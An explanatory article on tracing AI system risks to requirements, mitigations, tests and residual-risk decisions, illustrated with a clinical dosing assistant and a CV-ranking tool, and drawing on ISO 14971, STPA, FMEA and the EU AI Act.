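# Traceability from AI risks to tests and mitigations as evidence for regulators and executives

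## What traceability means and where it comes from

Traceability is the practice of keeping a record that links each known risk of a system to the measures that reduce it, the tests that check those measures, and the risk that remains. Someone who did not build the system, such as a regulator or an executive approving a release, can use the record to check how the builders dealt with a particular risk. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices routinely keep such records, partly because regulators expect to see them. Providers of AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop these systems and place them on the market under their own names, increasingly face the same expectation.

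### One risk, from discovery to sign-off

Suppose a company is building an assistant that answers hospital doctors' questions about drug doses by searching a library of clinical guidelines. At a planning meeting, a pharmacist points out that if a publisher lowers the dose of a blood thinner in a new edition and the library still holds the old one, the assistant will recommend too high a dose, and a patient could bleed.

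The team records advice based on outdated clinical data as a *hazard*, meaning a potential source of harm. The international standard for medical device risk, ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard. An old guideline in the library can harm a patient only when a doctor asks about that drug for them. The *risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Here the team rates the severity as high and the probability as modest, but too high to ignore.

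People often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, and AI researchers do so more than most. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) illustrates the difference with the hazard of a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups. To state the risk, the assessor has to add a severity ("critical" in Khlaaf's example) and a likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten). The same hazard can therefore carry a very different risk in another setting. For example, a model that gives an outdated drug dose poses less risk in a history of medicine seminar than on a hospital ward.

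The team then writes a *requirement*, a statement of what the system must or must not do that is precise enough for someone to check. Here, the requirement is that the assistant must not quote a dose from a guideline that its publisher replaced more than 24 hours ago. "The assistant should be up to date" would be too vague. This kind of requirement starts from the harm, whereas most start from what the customer wants the product to do. Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. The ordinary system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for its turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a stated limit.

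The team needs a *mitigation* to meet its requirement. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, whether it is part of the design, a safeguard or an instruction to users. (ISO 14971 and related standards call this a "risk control".) The engineers write a program that runs every night, compares the library with the publishers' current lists and deletes anything out of date.

The next step is *verification*, which means checking that the system meets its stated requirements. Testers plant 200 replaced guidelines in a copy of the library, let the program run, and ask the assistant about each drug. The assistant quotes an old dose twice, both times because the publisher had changed the guideline's title along with its text. The engineers fix the matching rule and repeat the test, and the assistant quotes no old doses.

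*Validation* is checking that the system is fit for its intended purpose in real use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, repeats the engineers' usual shorthand that verification checks whether we built the system right and validation checks whether we built the right system. Validation can fail even when verification succeeds. On a trial ward, observers notice that doctors print the assistant's answers and pin them up beside the drug cabinet, where they stay for weeks. The software has met its requirement, but the staff are still working from old doses.

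The team adds an expiry date to every printout. A publisher may still announce a change late, or a doctor may ignore the expiry date. The risk that remains after mitigations are in place is called *residual risk*. The company's medical director reads the whole chain, judges the residual risk acceptable given how much time the assistant saves, and signs off on one particular version of the software.

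A year later the nightly program has become expensive to run, and a new engineer proposes running it weekly. The engineer can follow the record from the program to the 24-hour requirement and then to the bleeding patient, and will find that this seemingly harmless saving reopens a decision the medical director made.

### Following a requirement forwards and backwards

Software engineers used the word "traceability" well before anyone applied it to AI. *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) gives the standard definition, "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins through specification and development to use and later revision. Gotel and Finkelstein spent a year questioning and observing more than 100 practitioners, and reviewed over 100 software tools. They found that people who complained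 about poor traceability did not agree on what it was. Some defined it by its purpose, some by the technique for achieving it, and others by the kind of information it connected.

Each direction reveals a different kind of mistake. Tracing forwards from a requirement to its design, code and test reveals features that nobody built or tested. Tracing backwards from a piece of code or a test reveals items with no requirement behind them, which NASA's rule on software traceability, *SWE-052*, calls "orphans". An orphan may be an unnecessary feature, which adds complexity and new places for things to go wrong. It may also be a necessary feature whose requirement nobody wrote down, in which case the project team has to add the requirement.

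The backward direction is the more demanding of the two, I would argue the more revealing as well, because it asks for a reason.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes a technical report on configuration management that defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing".

NASA's rule also shows how traceability went from a bookkeeping technique to a safety technique. Early versions required project managers to link software requirements only to higher-level requirements. A later revision also required links from software requirements to system hazards, for all but the least critical classes of software. A reviewer could then start from a hazard that might destroy a spacecraft and check which software requirements addressed it.

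### How safety engineering made the practice compulsory

Structured risk analysis developed alongside aviation, aerospace and nuclear power, according to BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Engineers in those industries devised methods such as fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The medical device industry later adopted structured risk analysis too. According to *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices*, ISO 14971 built on a 1997 European standard and a 1998 international one, and its first edition appeared in 2000. The third edition dates from 2019, and ISO confirmed it in March 2025.

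ISO 14971 is voluntary, but in practice a manufacturer has little reason to take another approach. *Open ventilator evaluation framework*, a comparison of the rules for emergency ventilators in four countries, reports that risk management on this model became central to device approval in most jurisdictions after the 2007 edition. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* found that British and American regulators both treat the standard as the main guide to risk management, while EU law makes continuous risk management binding without prescribing a method. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* notes that the European standard for medical device software also requires compliance with ISO 14971.

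The heart of the matter is the clause on the *risk management file*, the collected records of everything the manufacturer did about risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), which reproduces ISO's own guidance, sets out what the clause demands. For every hazard it has identified, the manufacturer must be able to trace a path to

- the risk analysis, which estimates how probable and how severe the harm is;
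- the risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with the manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk;
- the implementation and verification of the risk controls;
- the evaluation of the residual risk.

The purpose is to prove completeness, so the manufacturer has to show that no hazard on its list was dropped partway through the process. This is a strong guarantee for the listed hazards, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody listed. If the pharmacist had missed the planning meeting, the dosing assistant's file could have been in perfect order without mentioning outdated guidelines.

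Verification in this clause means checking separately that the control is in place and that it works. For the dosing assistant, a log showing that the program ran every night would prove only that the control is in place. To show that the control works, someone has to demonstrate that the old doses disappear. According to the guidance, evidence of effectiveness can require clinical data or studies of how people use the device.

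Under the standard, the file can be spread across several documents and systems, in any format, provided that the manufacturer can assemble it in good time for an audit or a design change. An index showing where to find the records for each hazard is enough to link them, but the manufacturer has to update the links whenever the device changes or new information arrives.

The standard is stricter about who decides and when. The manufacturer's plan must name the people with authority to approve decisions about risk. The manufacturer should also fix its criteria for acceptable risk before it starts the assessment, so that the results don't influence the criteria. The standard does not set a level of acceptable risk. A complete file therefore shows that a company applied its own criteria consistently, but readers have to judge separately whether those criteria were sensible.

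Aviation and automotive standards have their own traceability requirements. DO-178C, the standard that certification authorities accept for airborne software, calls for links in both directions between requirements, code and tests, with more detail where a failure would have worse consequences. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires each safety requirement to refer to its source, its implementation and its verification method.

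Safety engineers rely heavily on these links for software because its failure rate is hard to estimate. They can measure how often a mechanical part wears out, but software faults are systematic, which means that a given combination of inputs triggers the fault every time and the fault stays hidden until that combination arises. Khlaaf points out that, under ISO 26262, only a change to the design, the documentation or some similar factor can remove the cause of such a failure. The ISO 14971 guidance adds that experts have no agreed method for estimating the probability of systematic faults, and advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing them. Without a trustworthy failure rate, much of the case for safety has to rest on showing what the engineers considered, what they built in response and how they checked it.

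### Traceability, transparency and logging

AI policy has made the term "traceability" less precise. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for AI in medical imaging, reports that the European Union's expert group on AI treated traceability as part of transparency, along with explainability and open communication about a system's limitations. *FUTURE-AI* itself explains traceability as a duty to document the whole development process, including the data and the people involved, and to keep track of how the system functions.

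*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term, and concludes that traceability means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. This makes transparency one of several tools for traceability, rather than the reverse, and useful when it helps somebody hold the system's makers to account. Kroll and colleagues later call transparency the weaker idea, because traceability ties records and disclosures to a review at a particular stage or handover.

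Traceability and transparency can each exist without the other. If the maker of the dosing assistant published its source code and its whole guideline library, it would be transparent, but a reader still couldn't tell why the limit is 24 hours and not a week. A device manufacturer that shows its risk management file only to a regulator has traceability without public transparency.

*Event logging* is the automatic recording of what a system does while it runs. Flight data recorders do this in aircraft, and the EU AI Act requires it in high-risk AI systems, the classes of system subject to its strictest product duties. A log from the dosing assistant might show that the assistant quoted a dose at 3:10 a.m. from a guideline that had been replaced. An investigator would need that entry, but also information the log does not contain: whether anyone had foreseen the problem, which safeguard should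 have prevented it and who had accepted the remaining risk. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour, and to link the outcome to the people responsible. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) similarly argue for recording organisational steps as well as technical ones, because organisations shape the decisions their people make.

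Azarang distinguishes provenance, which concerns where a thing came from, from traceability, which concerns how things relate to one another. A third term, justifiability, concerns whether the evidence available at the time justified the release. These distinctions matter to anyone approving a release because a flawless trail can still lead to a bad decision, and only a check of justifiability can end in a refusal.

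### Why software teams record what changed but seldom why

Changes to software are easy to trace because programmers share code through version control systems such as Git, which save every change with its author and time. Yet Kroll and colleagues observe that teams record their decisions about changing requirements or goals in ad hoc documents at best. The exceptions are heavily regulated fields such as medical devices and flight control. In the dosing example, version control would show that an engineer set a timer to 24 hours on a certain Tuesday, but the pharmacist's remark that led to the change would survive only if someone had written it down.

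Gotel and Finkelstein had found the problem in the same place three decades earlier. They distinguished between what happens to a requirement before it enters the written specification and what happens after. Tools of the time could follow a requirement from the specification into design and code fairly well. Most of the problems that practitioners reported came from the earlier stage, when people argue, compromise and merge several wishes into one sentence. The specification records that sentence without the discussion that led to it.

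Their explanation is mainly about incentives. The person who could record a reason does the work, but someone else benefits, perhaps years later. Managers treat the task as optional and allow too little time for it, and often it is nobody's job. Interest drops further once the client has signed off the specification. Some of the knowledge is also tacit and hard to write down. The people who hold it cannot foresee what later readers will want to know, so practitioners who needed an answer tended to look for a colleague who had been there. Gotel and Finkelstein doubted that technology alone would fix any of this. Their evidence is old, and the focus groups all came from one British company, but Kroll and colleagues describe recognisably the same pattern in 2026.

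With AI systems, even the automatic half of the record is incomplete. How an AI system behaves depends on the version of the model, its written instructions, the tools it can use and the settings for retrieving documents, and any of these can change while the code stays the same. An engineer investigating why the dosing assistant began to answer differently could therefore find no change in the code history. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to build and deliver software and AI systems. None of them, by default, records a fingerprint computed from that whole combination of model, instructions, tools and settings, which would change whenever any part did. Of the 27 platforms that serve models or agents, 16 give each version a number, but a version number cannot prove what was running.

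## Turning an identified risk into a testable requirement

The dosing assistant's team started with a specific risk, because the pharmacist described one mistake and the injury it could cause. Most entries in a risk register, the list an organisation keeps of the risks it knows about, are vaguer. A typical entry is "the system may be biased". No test result could contradict that sentence, so it gives engineers no target to build towards and reviewers nothing to check.

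### From a register entry to a condition that can fail

The way out is to write down how the harm would come about. ISO 14971 separates this into a hazard, a sequence of events, a hazardous situation and a harm, and the same steps work outside medicine. Suppose a company sells software that ranks CVs for employers. Its analysts could replace the vague entry with this chain:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
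| Hazard | The model gives lower scores to CVs with career gaps, a pattern it learned from past hiring |
| Sequence of events | More women than men have gaps, often from parental leave; the software ranks them lower; the recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs |
| Hazardous situation | A qualified woman's CV falls below the cut and no person reads it |
| Harm | She loses a fair chance of the job |
| Requirement | For each advertised position, among applicants who meet the minimum qualifications, the shortlisting rate for women must be at least 80% of the rate for men |

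The requirement has a measure (the ratio of two shortlisting rates), a threshold (80%) and a population (the qualified applicants for one position). If the software shortlists 30% of the qualified men and 21% of the qualified women, the ratio is 70% and the software fails.

The population is the easiest of these to get wrong. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), an analysis of data from the hiring-software vendor pymetrics, argues that anyone checking such a vendor should analyse each position separately, because one algorithm influences many jobs at many employers. Pooling the positions can hide a problem. If the software shortlists 30% of men and 15% of women for a warehouse job, and the reverse for an office job with as many applicants of each sex, the pooled rates are identical even though the warehouse job fails, with a ratio of 50%.

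Rewriting the entry as a requirement also narrows it. The requirement above doesn't cover age or disability, or a model that fails to recognise foreign degrees. Each of those needs its own chain and its own requirement, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth the work.

### Two ways of finding hazards

A team can only write chains for hazards it has thought of, so safety engineers search for hazards systematically. One method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), goes back to military technology of the 1940s and starts from the parts of a system. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The analyst lists the functions of each component, or the steps of a process, and works out how each could go wrong. For each failure, the analyst notes the effect, the cause and the controls that might detect it, then scores severity, likelihood and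 difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000, which helps the team decide what to fix first.

Multiplying the scores for severity, likelihood and detection gives a crude guide to priority. A failure that scores 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 2 for detection comes to 40, and so does one that scores 2 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 4 for detection, but most people would want to fix the first one sooner.

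*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI. The failure modes it lists include shortcut learning, tool timeouts, and changes to a document library that pass straight into the system's answers. The dosing assistant failed in this last way.

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from control. It rests on an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson. The idea, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, and not with a broken component. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out four steps:

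1. The analyst names the losses to avoid, where a loss means that something a stakeholder values is violated or disregarded, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation.
3. For each control action, the analyst considers whether a hazard would follow if the controller failed to act, acted wrongly or acted at the wrong time.
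4. The analyst works out why that might happen and writes safety requirements to prevent it.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out that each resulting requirement has a concrete trace to a hazard and a loss.

The choice of method can affect which hazards an analyst finds. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to one car safety system, which warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. Only the FMEA list included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Switching is one of the brake system's functions, so an analyst who goes through them one by one will reach it. Only the STPA list included unnecessary braking caused by a false collision signal,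 which came up when the analyst considered a command that arrives too early.

Sulaman and colleagues concluded that FMEA and STPA give similar results. But only one person did each analysis. The FMEA analyst had 20 years' experience in industry and the STPA analyst had about five in research, so some of the difference in results may come from the analysts rather than the methods.

The gap looks wider when the system includes organisations. In the 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to an image generator for artists. With each method, they found that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only with STPA did they find that the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late to build the filters. For STPA, they had drawn both teams as controllers, whereas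 their FMEA covered only the filtering steps. This was a proof of concept on one product, but it suggests using STPA wherever a safeguard depends on a handover between people.

A thorough analysis takes time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework* estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can generate 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. It proposes having language models do the repetitive parts, but a tool that does this has hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool, and one of the hazards it found was that the tool might email out a safety report with unresolved errors.

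### Where the threshold comes from

The 80% in the hiring example needs a justification. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes the choice as deciding how large a gap between the ideal model and the actual one is acceptable, and whether every relevant subgroup must meet the threshold. Engineers can measure the gap, but how much of it is acceptable is a value judgement. The requirement still needs a number. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, counts measuring performance without an absolute threshold as a compliance gap, and "better than baseline" doesn't qualify as an absolute threshold.

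Sometimes a test threshold comes from law. The 80% threshold comes from the American "four-fifths rule", which *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) traces to a federal regulation and describes as an initial screening tool for discrimination. A legal source gives a threshold authority only for its legal purpose. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an employer can meet the rule and still break American discrimination law, and that courts have recognised that further statistical tests may be necessary. A company selling in Europe can use the same figure, but has to justify it on other grounds.

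The rule also ignores sampling error, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out, so small samples trigger it easily. If every applicant in two groups of 50 has a 20% chance of selection, the lower selection rate will fall below 80% of the higher one more than half the time by luck alone. A requirement based on the rule should therefore state a minimum number of applicants.

Another source is existing performance. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula for the pass rate in robustness tests:

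threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its technical documentation, the tolerance is the largest drop it declares acceptable, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or a standard. If the provider claimed 92% and allows a drop of 3 percentage points, and the floor is 85%, the system has to reach 89%. The provider still picks the tolerance, and allowing a drop of 10 points would lower the threshold to the 85% floor, but a reviewer can see that choice and object to it.

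Human performance can also serve as the baseline. For the dosing assistant, the company could measure how often doctors on the same wards quote an outdated dose when they look it up themselves. The comparison is only fair if both face the same questions. But matching the doctors' average may not be good enough, because a single software fault can cause the same mistake on every ward at once.

If there is no law or baseline, a team can consult the people affected. This often settles which harms count before anyone discusses numbers. For the image generator, Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight developers and evaluators, then turned what they valued, such as creativity and accessibility, into the list of losses. The result depends on who is invited. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*,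 wrote guiding questions for hiring software with a bank's developers and compliance staff. The groups they list do not include job applicants, who would suffer most from a bad threshold.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

Suppose the CV software scores 76%, and the company then decides that 75% is acceptable after all. Even if it has a good argument for 75%, a reviewer learns nothing from the pass, because a team that sets the threshold after seeing the score can always choose one the system meets. To prevent this, *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) recommends recording the exact thresholds in a time-stamped file before the analysis begins.

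Besides the threshold, a team can adjust the prompts and the scoring rules. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that experiments with AI are so cheap to repeat that researchers can try many versions and publish one. It says they should disclose how many prompts they tried and decide in advance how to treat refusals and garbled answers. The treatment of refusals can determine whether a system passes. If the dosing assistant answers 88 of 100 questions correctly, gets four wrong and refuses eight, it scores 88% with the refusals counted as failures and almost 96% with them left out, so it would fail a 95% threshold under the first rule and pass under the second.

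Researchers may also be tempted to think of a subgroup analysis after seeing the data and then report it as planned, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists as a threat to a study.

*Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how language models represent upcoming choices internally, gives an example of a binding threshold. The researchers froze their thresholds and ran the main test once, on 293 held-out pairs of examples. Three of the comparisons failed, and the researchers recorded the verdict as "not met". They continued exploring with other data, labelled that work separately, and accept that confirming any new idea would require a fresh test set. A company can treat a failed requirement the same way. If the threshold was wrong, the company can change it, record why and test again on new data.

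### Breaking legal duties into checks

Some requirements start from a law instead of a hazard. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 groups. Seven follow the principles of the EU's expert group on AI, such as human oversight, transparency and fairness. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper then breaks these groups down into 48 sub-requirements and 66 checks.

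They label each check by its target (data, model, processes or final product) and by its type. A *control* is an organisational safeguard, such as a documented policy or a log. A *test* is an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves. Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. Five of the tests concern technical robustness and safety, while four groups, including human oversight, have no tests. Some of the tests amount to confirming that somebody else tested the system, for example by assessing whether it "has been exposed to extreme loads".

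This imbalance partly reflects the Act, which requires a great deal of documentation and management. Even so, a provider could satisfy four-fifths of the list without measuring what its system does.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping at Scania, the Swedish vehicle maker, on software that monitors a vehicle's internal network for cyberattacks. They covered ten of the 11 groups, leaving out societal and environmental well-being. The results link the Act's duties to recognisable engineering work. Under robustness, for instance, the team tested the detector with heavy simulated traffic and synthetic attacks, and a human verifies low-confidence detections. But some entries describe finished work while others are instructions, such as to "ensure" a fallback mode. No entry contains a numerical pass mark, so any number would satisfy the instruction to "Provide detection rate".

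To turn that entry into a requirement, the engineers would have to add the missing parts. The requirement might be that, at the network's highest traffic load, the detector must flag at least 95% of the attacks in an agreed test set within 100 milliseconds, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving. Each figure would then need its own justification.

Few organisations seem to have got that far. *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach et al., 2026) reports interviews with ten experts from industry and academia and a survey of 15 professionals, including requirements engineers, project managers and machine learning engineers. Fourteen of the 15 considered the AI Act at least "rather important" for their organisation or projects, but only one reported internal requirements fully implemented and monitored. Six relied mainly on documented reviews with checklists,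 tables or wikis, and none ran automated checks as part of software development. Seven named poor coverage of subgroups as a barrier to using their data, and without that coverage nobody can test the hiring requirement above. The sample is small, and recruiting partly through the researchers' own networks probably favoured organisations already interested in the Act.

TERE4AI, an open source tool, uses language models to draft such requirements from a system's documentation, citing the provisions of the EU AI Act behind each one. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, used it to generate 250 requirements for a CV-ranking tool and a medical imaging tool. Five AI ethics experts rated a random sample of 37 requirements based on the articles that govern the system itself. A majority scored each one 4 or 5 out of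 5 for correctness and for completeness, and judged 36 specific to the system.

These scores are less informative than they look. The experts agreed with each other on correctness and completeness slightly less than chance would produce. This can happen when nearly every score is high, and it means the ratings cannot separate the better requirements from the weaker ones. The study did not compare the tool with any alternative, such as a general chatbot or a person with a template. The experts judged the requirements against the wording of the Act and were not asked to rate whether a tester could check each one. Some still commented that subjective wording left open how much a provider had to do and how anyone would verify it.

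### Behaviour that no single rule captures

Some of that subjective wording may be unavoidable. For example, the dosing assistant must "escalate appropriately" to the on-call pharmacist. A good pharmacist knows when a question is more serious than it sounds, but couldn't list every sign. Any exact rule will be wrong in some cases, and a team that trains its system to satisfy the rule may make it worse at judging when to escalate. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe a related difficulty with AI in general. Everyone agrees that a crashing aeroplane is unsafe, but people disagree about which outcomes of an AI system are acceptable, and the answer often depends on the context.

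Leaving the phrase unchanged is not much better. In the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues, the "human fallback" check is a control that confirms the system has a way to hand over to a person when it fails. The dosing assistant could pass that check without ever handing over to a person.

The team can accept that the whole of "appropriately" is out of reach and still write rules for the clear cases, where an action is plainly obligatory or plainly forbidden. STPA helps to find them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies the method to machine learning software, goes through each control action and considers what happens if it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too soon. Doing the same for escalation might give the team these rules:

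- If a doctor reports that a patient on a blood thinner is bleeding, the assistant must alert the pharmacist in its next reply.
- If two current guidelines disagree about a dose, the assistant must not recommend either before a pharmacist has answered.
- Of the routine questions that a current guideline answers directly, the assistant must escalate no more than 2%, because pharmacists who receive constant false alarms will start to ignore them.

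Testers can write cases for each of these rules that the assistant could fail. The third rule matters as much as the others because an assistant that escalated everything would pass the first two.

Many cases fall between the clear ones and need judgement, which human reviewers can provide. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* describes a procedure for labelling outputs as safe or risky that would suit these cases. Two reviewers label each case independently, and the team measures their agreement beyond chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If kappa is below 0.6, the reviewers discuss their standards and label the cases again. The team excludes cases on which agreement stays too low from the main analysis and reports them separately. If experienced pharmacists can't agree on whether a case needs escalation, "appropriately" has no settled meaning for that case, and a pass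 rate would hide the disagreement.

Partial rules leave a gap. If a doctor describes the early signs of a stroke in an unusual way, the description may trigger none of the three rules, so an assistant that follows them all could still give a routine answer.

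## Linking risks, requirements, mitigations and tests

The dosing assistant's team now has one requirement about outdated guidelines and three about escalation, each with its own mitigations and tests. The team has to record which of these belong together, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the strokes that the escalation rules miss are a known gap or an oversight.

### The record as a graph

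A traceability record naturally forms a graph, which is a set of items with links between them. The items are risks, requirements, mitigations, tests, test results and decisions. Each link has a direction and a type, such as "answers" or "verifies", so that a reader knows how the two items are related.

| Type of link | Example from the dosing assistant | How many on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement answers risk | The 24-hour limit answers the risk of an outdated dose | Many to many |
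| Mitigation meets requirement | The nightly program meets the 24-hour limit | Many to many |
| Test verifies requirement | The test with 200 planted guidelines verifies the 24-hour limit | Many to many |
| Test exercises mitigation | The same test exercises the nightly program | Many to many |
| Result comes from test | "No old doses quoted" comes from the second run of that test | Many results to one test |
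| Decision accepts residual risk | The medical director's signature accepts the remaining chance of an outdated dose | Many to many |

Most of these links are many-to-many, meaning an item on either side can link to several on the other. The risk of an outdated dose needs two mitigations, the nightly program and the expiry date on printouts. The nightly program also reduces the risk that the assistant recommends a drug that regulators have since withdrawn.

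The medical software standard IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to link system requirements, software requirements, system tests and risk controls, according to Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues in *Implementation of Traceability Best Practices within the Medical Device Domain*. Manufacturers must also keep a trail linking each change request to the relevant problem report and approval.

A spreadsheet with one row per risk hides much of this. The row for the outdated dose might look like this:

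| Risk | Requirements | Mitigations | Tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated dose | 24-hour limit; expiry date on printouts | Nightly program; printed date | 200 planted guidelines | Passed |

The row lists two mitigations and one test but doesn't record which mitigation the test covered. The testers planted old guidelines and read the assistant's answers on a screen, and nobody has checked that the expiry date appears on the printed page. This gap is easy to miss because every cell in the row has an entry. In a graph, the printed date would have no link to any test, and a simple search would find the missing link.

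The spreadsheet also repeats shared items across rows. If the nightly program reduces three risks, it appears in three rows, and an engineer who wants to run it weekly may find one row and miss the other two. A traceability matrix partly solves this by listing one type of item down the side and another across the top, and marking each link. But a matrix covers only one pair of types, and the path from a risk to a test result involves several pairs. It is easier to store the graph in a machine-readable format and generate the tables from it.

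### Finding the gaps

Once the links exist, a program can search them for three kinds of gap:

- **Risks without tests.** The program starts at each risk and follows the links through requirements to tests and results. It lists every risk from which no path leads to a passing result on the current version.
- **Tests without a purpose.** The program starts at each test, works backwards and lists the orphans, which lead to no requirement.
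- **Mitigations that no test covers.** The program lists every mitigation without an "exercises" link from a test.

Untested mitigations are easy to overlook because the requirement they serve may well have a passing test. Suppose the dosing team adds a second safeguard that checks whether a guideline is still current when the assistant quotes it. If the nightly program has already deleted the old guidelines, the test with planted guidelines will pass even if the new safeguard doesn't work. The testers have to switch off the nightly program to check whether the new safeguard works.

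In the doctoral thesis *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, Rempel (2016) sorts the faults in such records into missing, superfluous and wrong links, and distinguishes faults in a single link from faults in a whole type of link. If one requirement has no test, somebody probably forgot it, but if none of a project's requirements link to tests, the project has left out a step of its process, which is more serious and takes longer to repair. Thirteen traceability experts rated the importance of each fault from 1 to 5. Missing types of link averaged 4.4, wrong types 4.0 and superfluous types 2.2.

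A search can find missing links, but it can't show whether an existing link is correct. If someone links a test of printing speed to the requirement for an expiry date, that requirement disappears from the list of gaps even though it is still untested. A reviewer therefore has to read some of the tests, starting with those for the most severe risks.

A correct link can also be insufficient. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, suggest using a matrix of hazards and requirements as evidence that the requirements are complete, though they say nobody can claim completeness with certainty except in trivial cases. A mark in the matrix shows that a hazard has a requirement, but the hazard may need more than one. They therefore also ask for a justification that each hazard needs no further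 requirements. The dosing team would struggle to write one for escalation, which has three requirements and still misses a stroke when a doctor describes it in an unusual way.

### What 90% coverage can hide

Managers often want the state of the record as a single number. The simplest is

coverage = (risks with at least one completed test) ÷ (all risks on the list)

Suppose the dosing assistant's list has grown to 40 risks, and 36 of them have a test. Coverage is 36 ÷ 40, or 90%. Sorting the risks by severity gives a different impression:

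| Severity | Risks | With a test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| High | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Medium | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Low | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| All | 40 | 36 | 90% |

A team could easily, without any bad intent, test every risk except those most likely to kill someone. A tester can check in an afternoon whether a hospital AI assistant misspells drug names, but finding out whether tired doctors overlook its warnings about fatal drug combinations may take months of observation on a ward. If the team starts with the risks that are easiest to test, its coverage will rise quickly and then stall before it reaches the severe ones.

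One remedy is to weight the risks by severity. If a critical risk counts 10, a high one 5, a medium one 2 and a low one 1, the list adds up to 124 points and the tested risks to 84, so coverage falls to 68%. This figure is less misleading, but readers still can't tell from it that no critical risk has a test, and someone has to defend the weights. Reporting coverage separately for each severity level avoids both problems. A team can also make it a rule not to release a version while any critical risk lacks a test.

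The result also depends on what counts as covered. A stricter definition counts a risk as covered only if every requirement that addresses it has a passing result on the current version. If 12 of the 36 tested risks have a second requirement that nobody has tested, strict coverage is 24 of 40 risks, or 60%.

The team could also manipulate the list of risks. It could reach 100% under the simple definition by deleting the four critical risks, or improve its score by splitting one well-tested risk into five. A reviewer who sees coverage rise should therefore check whether the list has changed. Both definitions also count weak and strong tests equally, so a test with three questions adds as much as one with 3,000.

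### One chain from hazard to claim

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with the help of tools and memory. Only 14 of the papers were mainly about whether an agent's behaviour and information stay valid over time. To show what a full chain would look like, they constructed a medical example about this problem:

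| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent gives advice based on outdated clinical data |
| Requirement | Advice that bears on medication must use data no more than 60 minutes old |
| Test scenario | Testers give the agent a blood test result that is too old |
| Runtime check | Software compares the age of the result with the limit |
| Intervention | The software blocks the advice until newer data arrives, and logs the decision |
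| Claim | The agent issues medication advice only on data within the 60-minute limit |
| Events that cancel the claim | A change to the format of the tool's data, or to the freshness rule |

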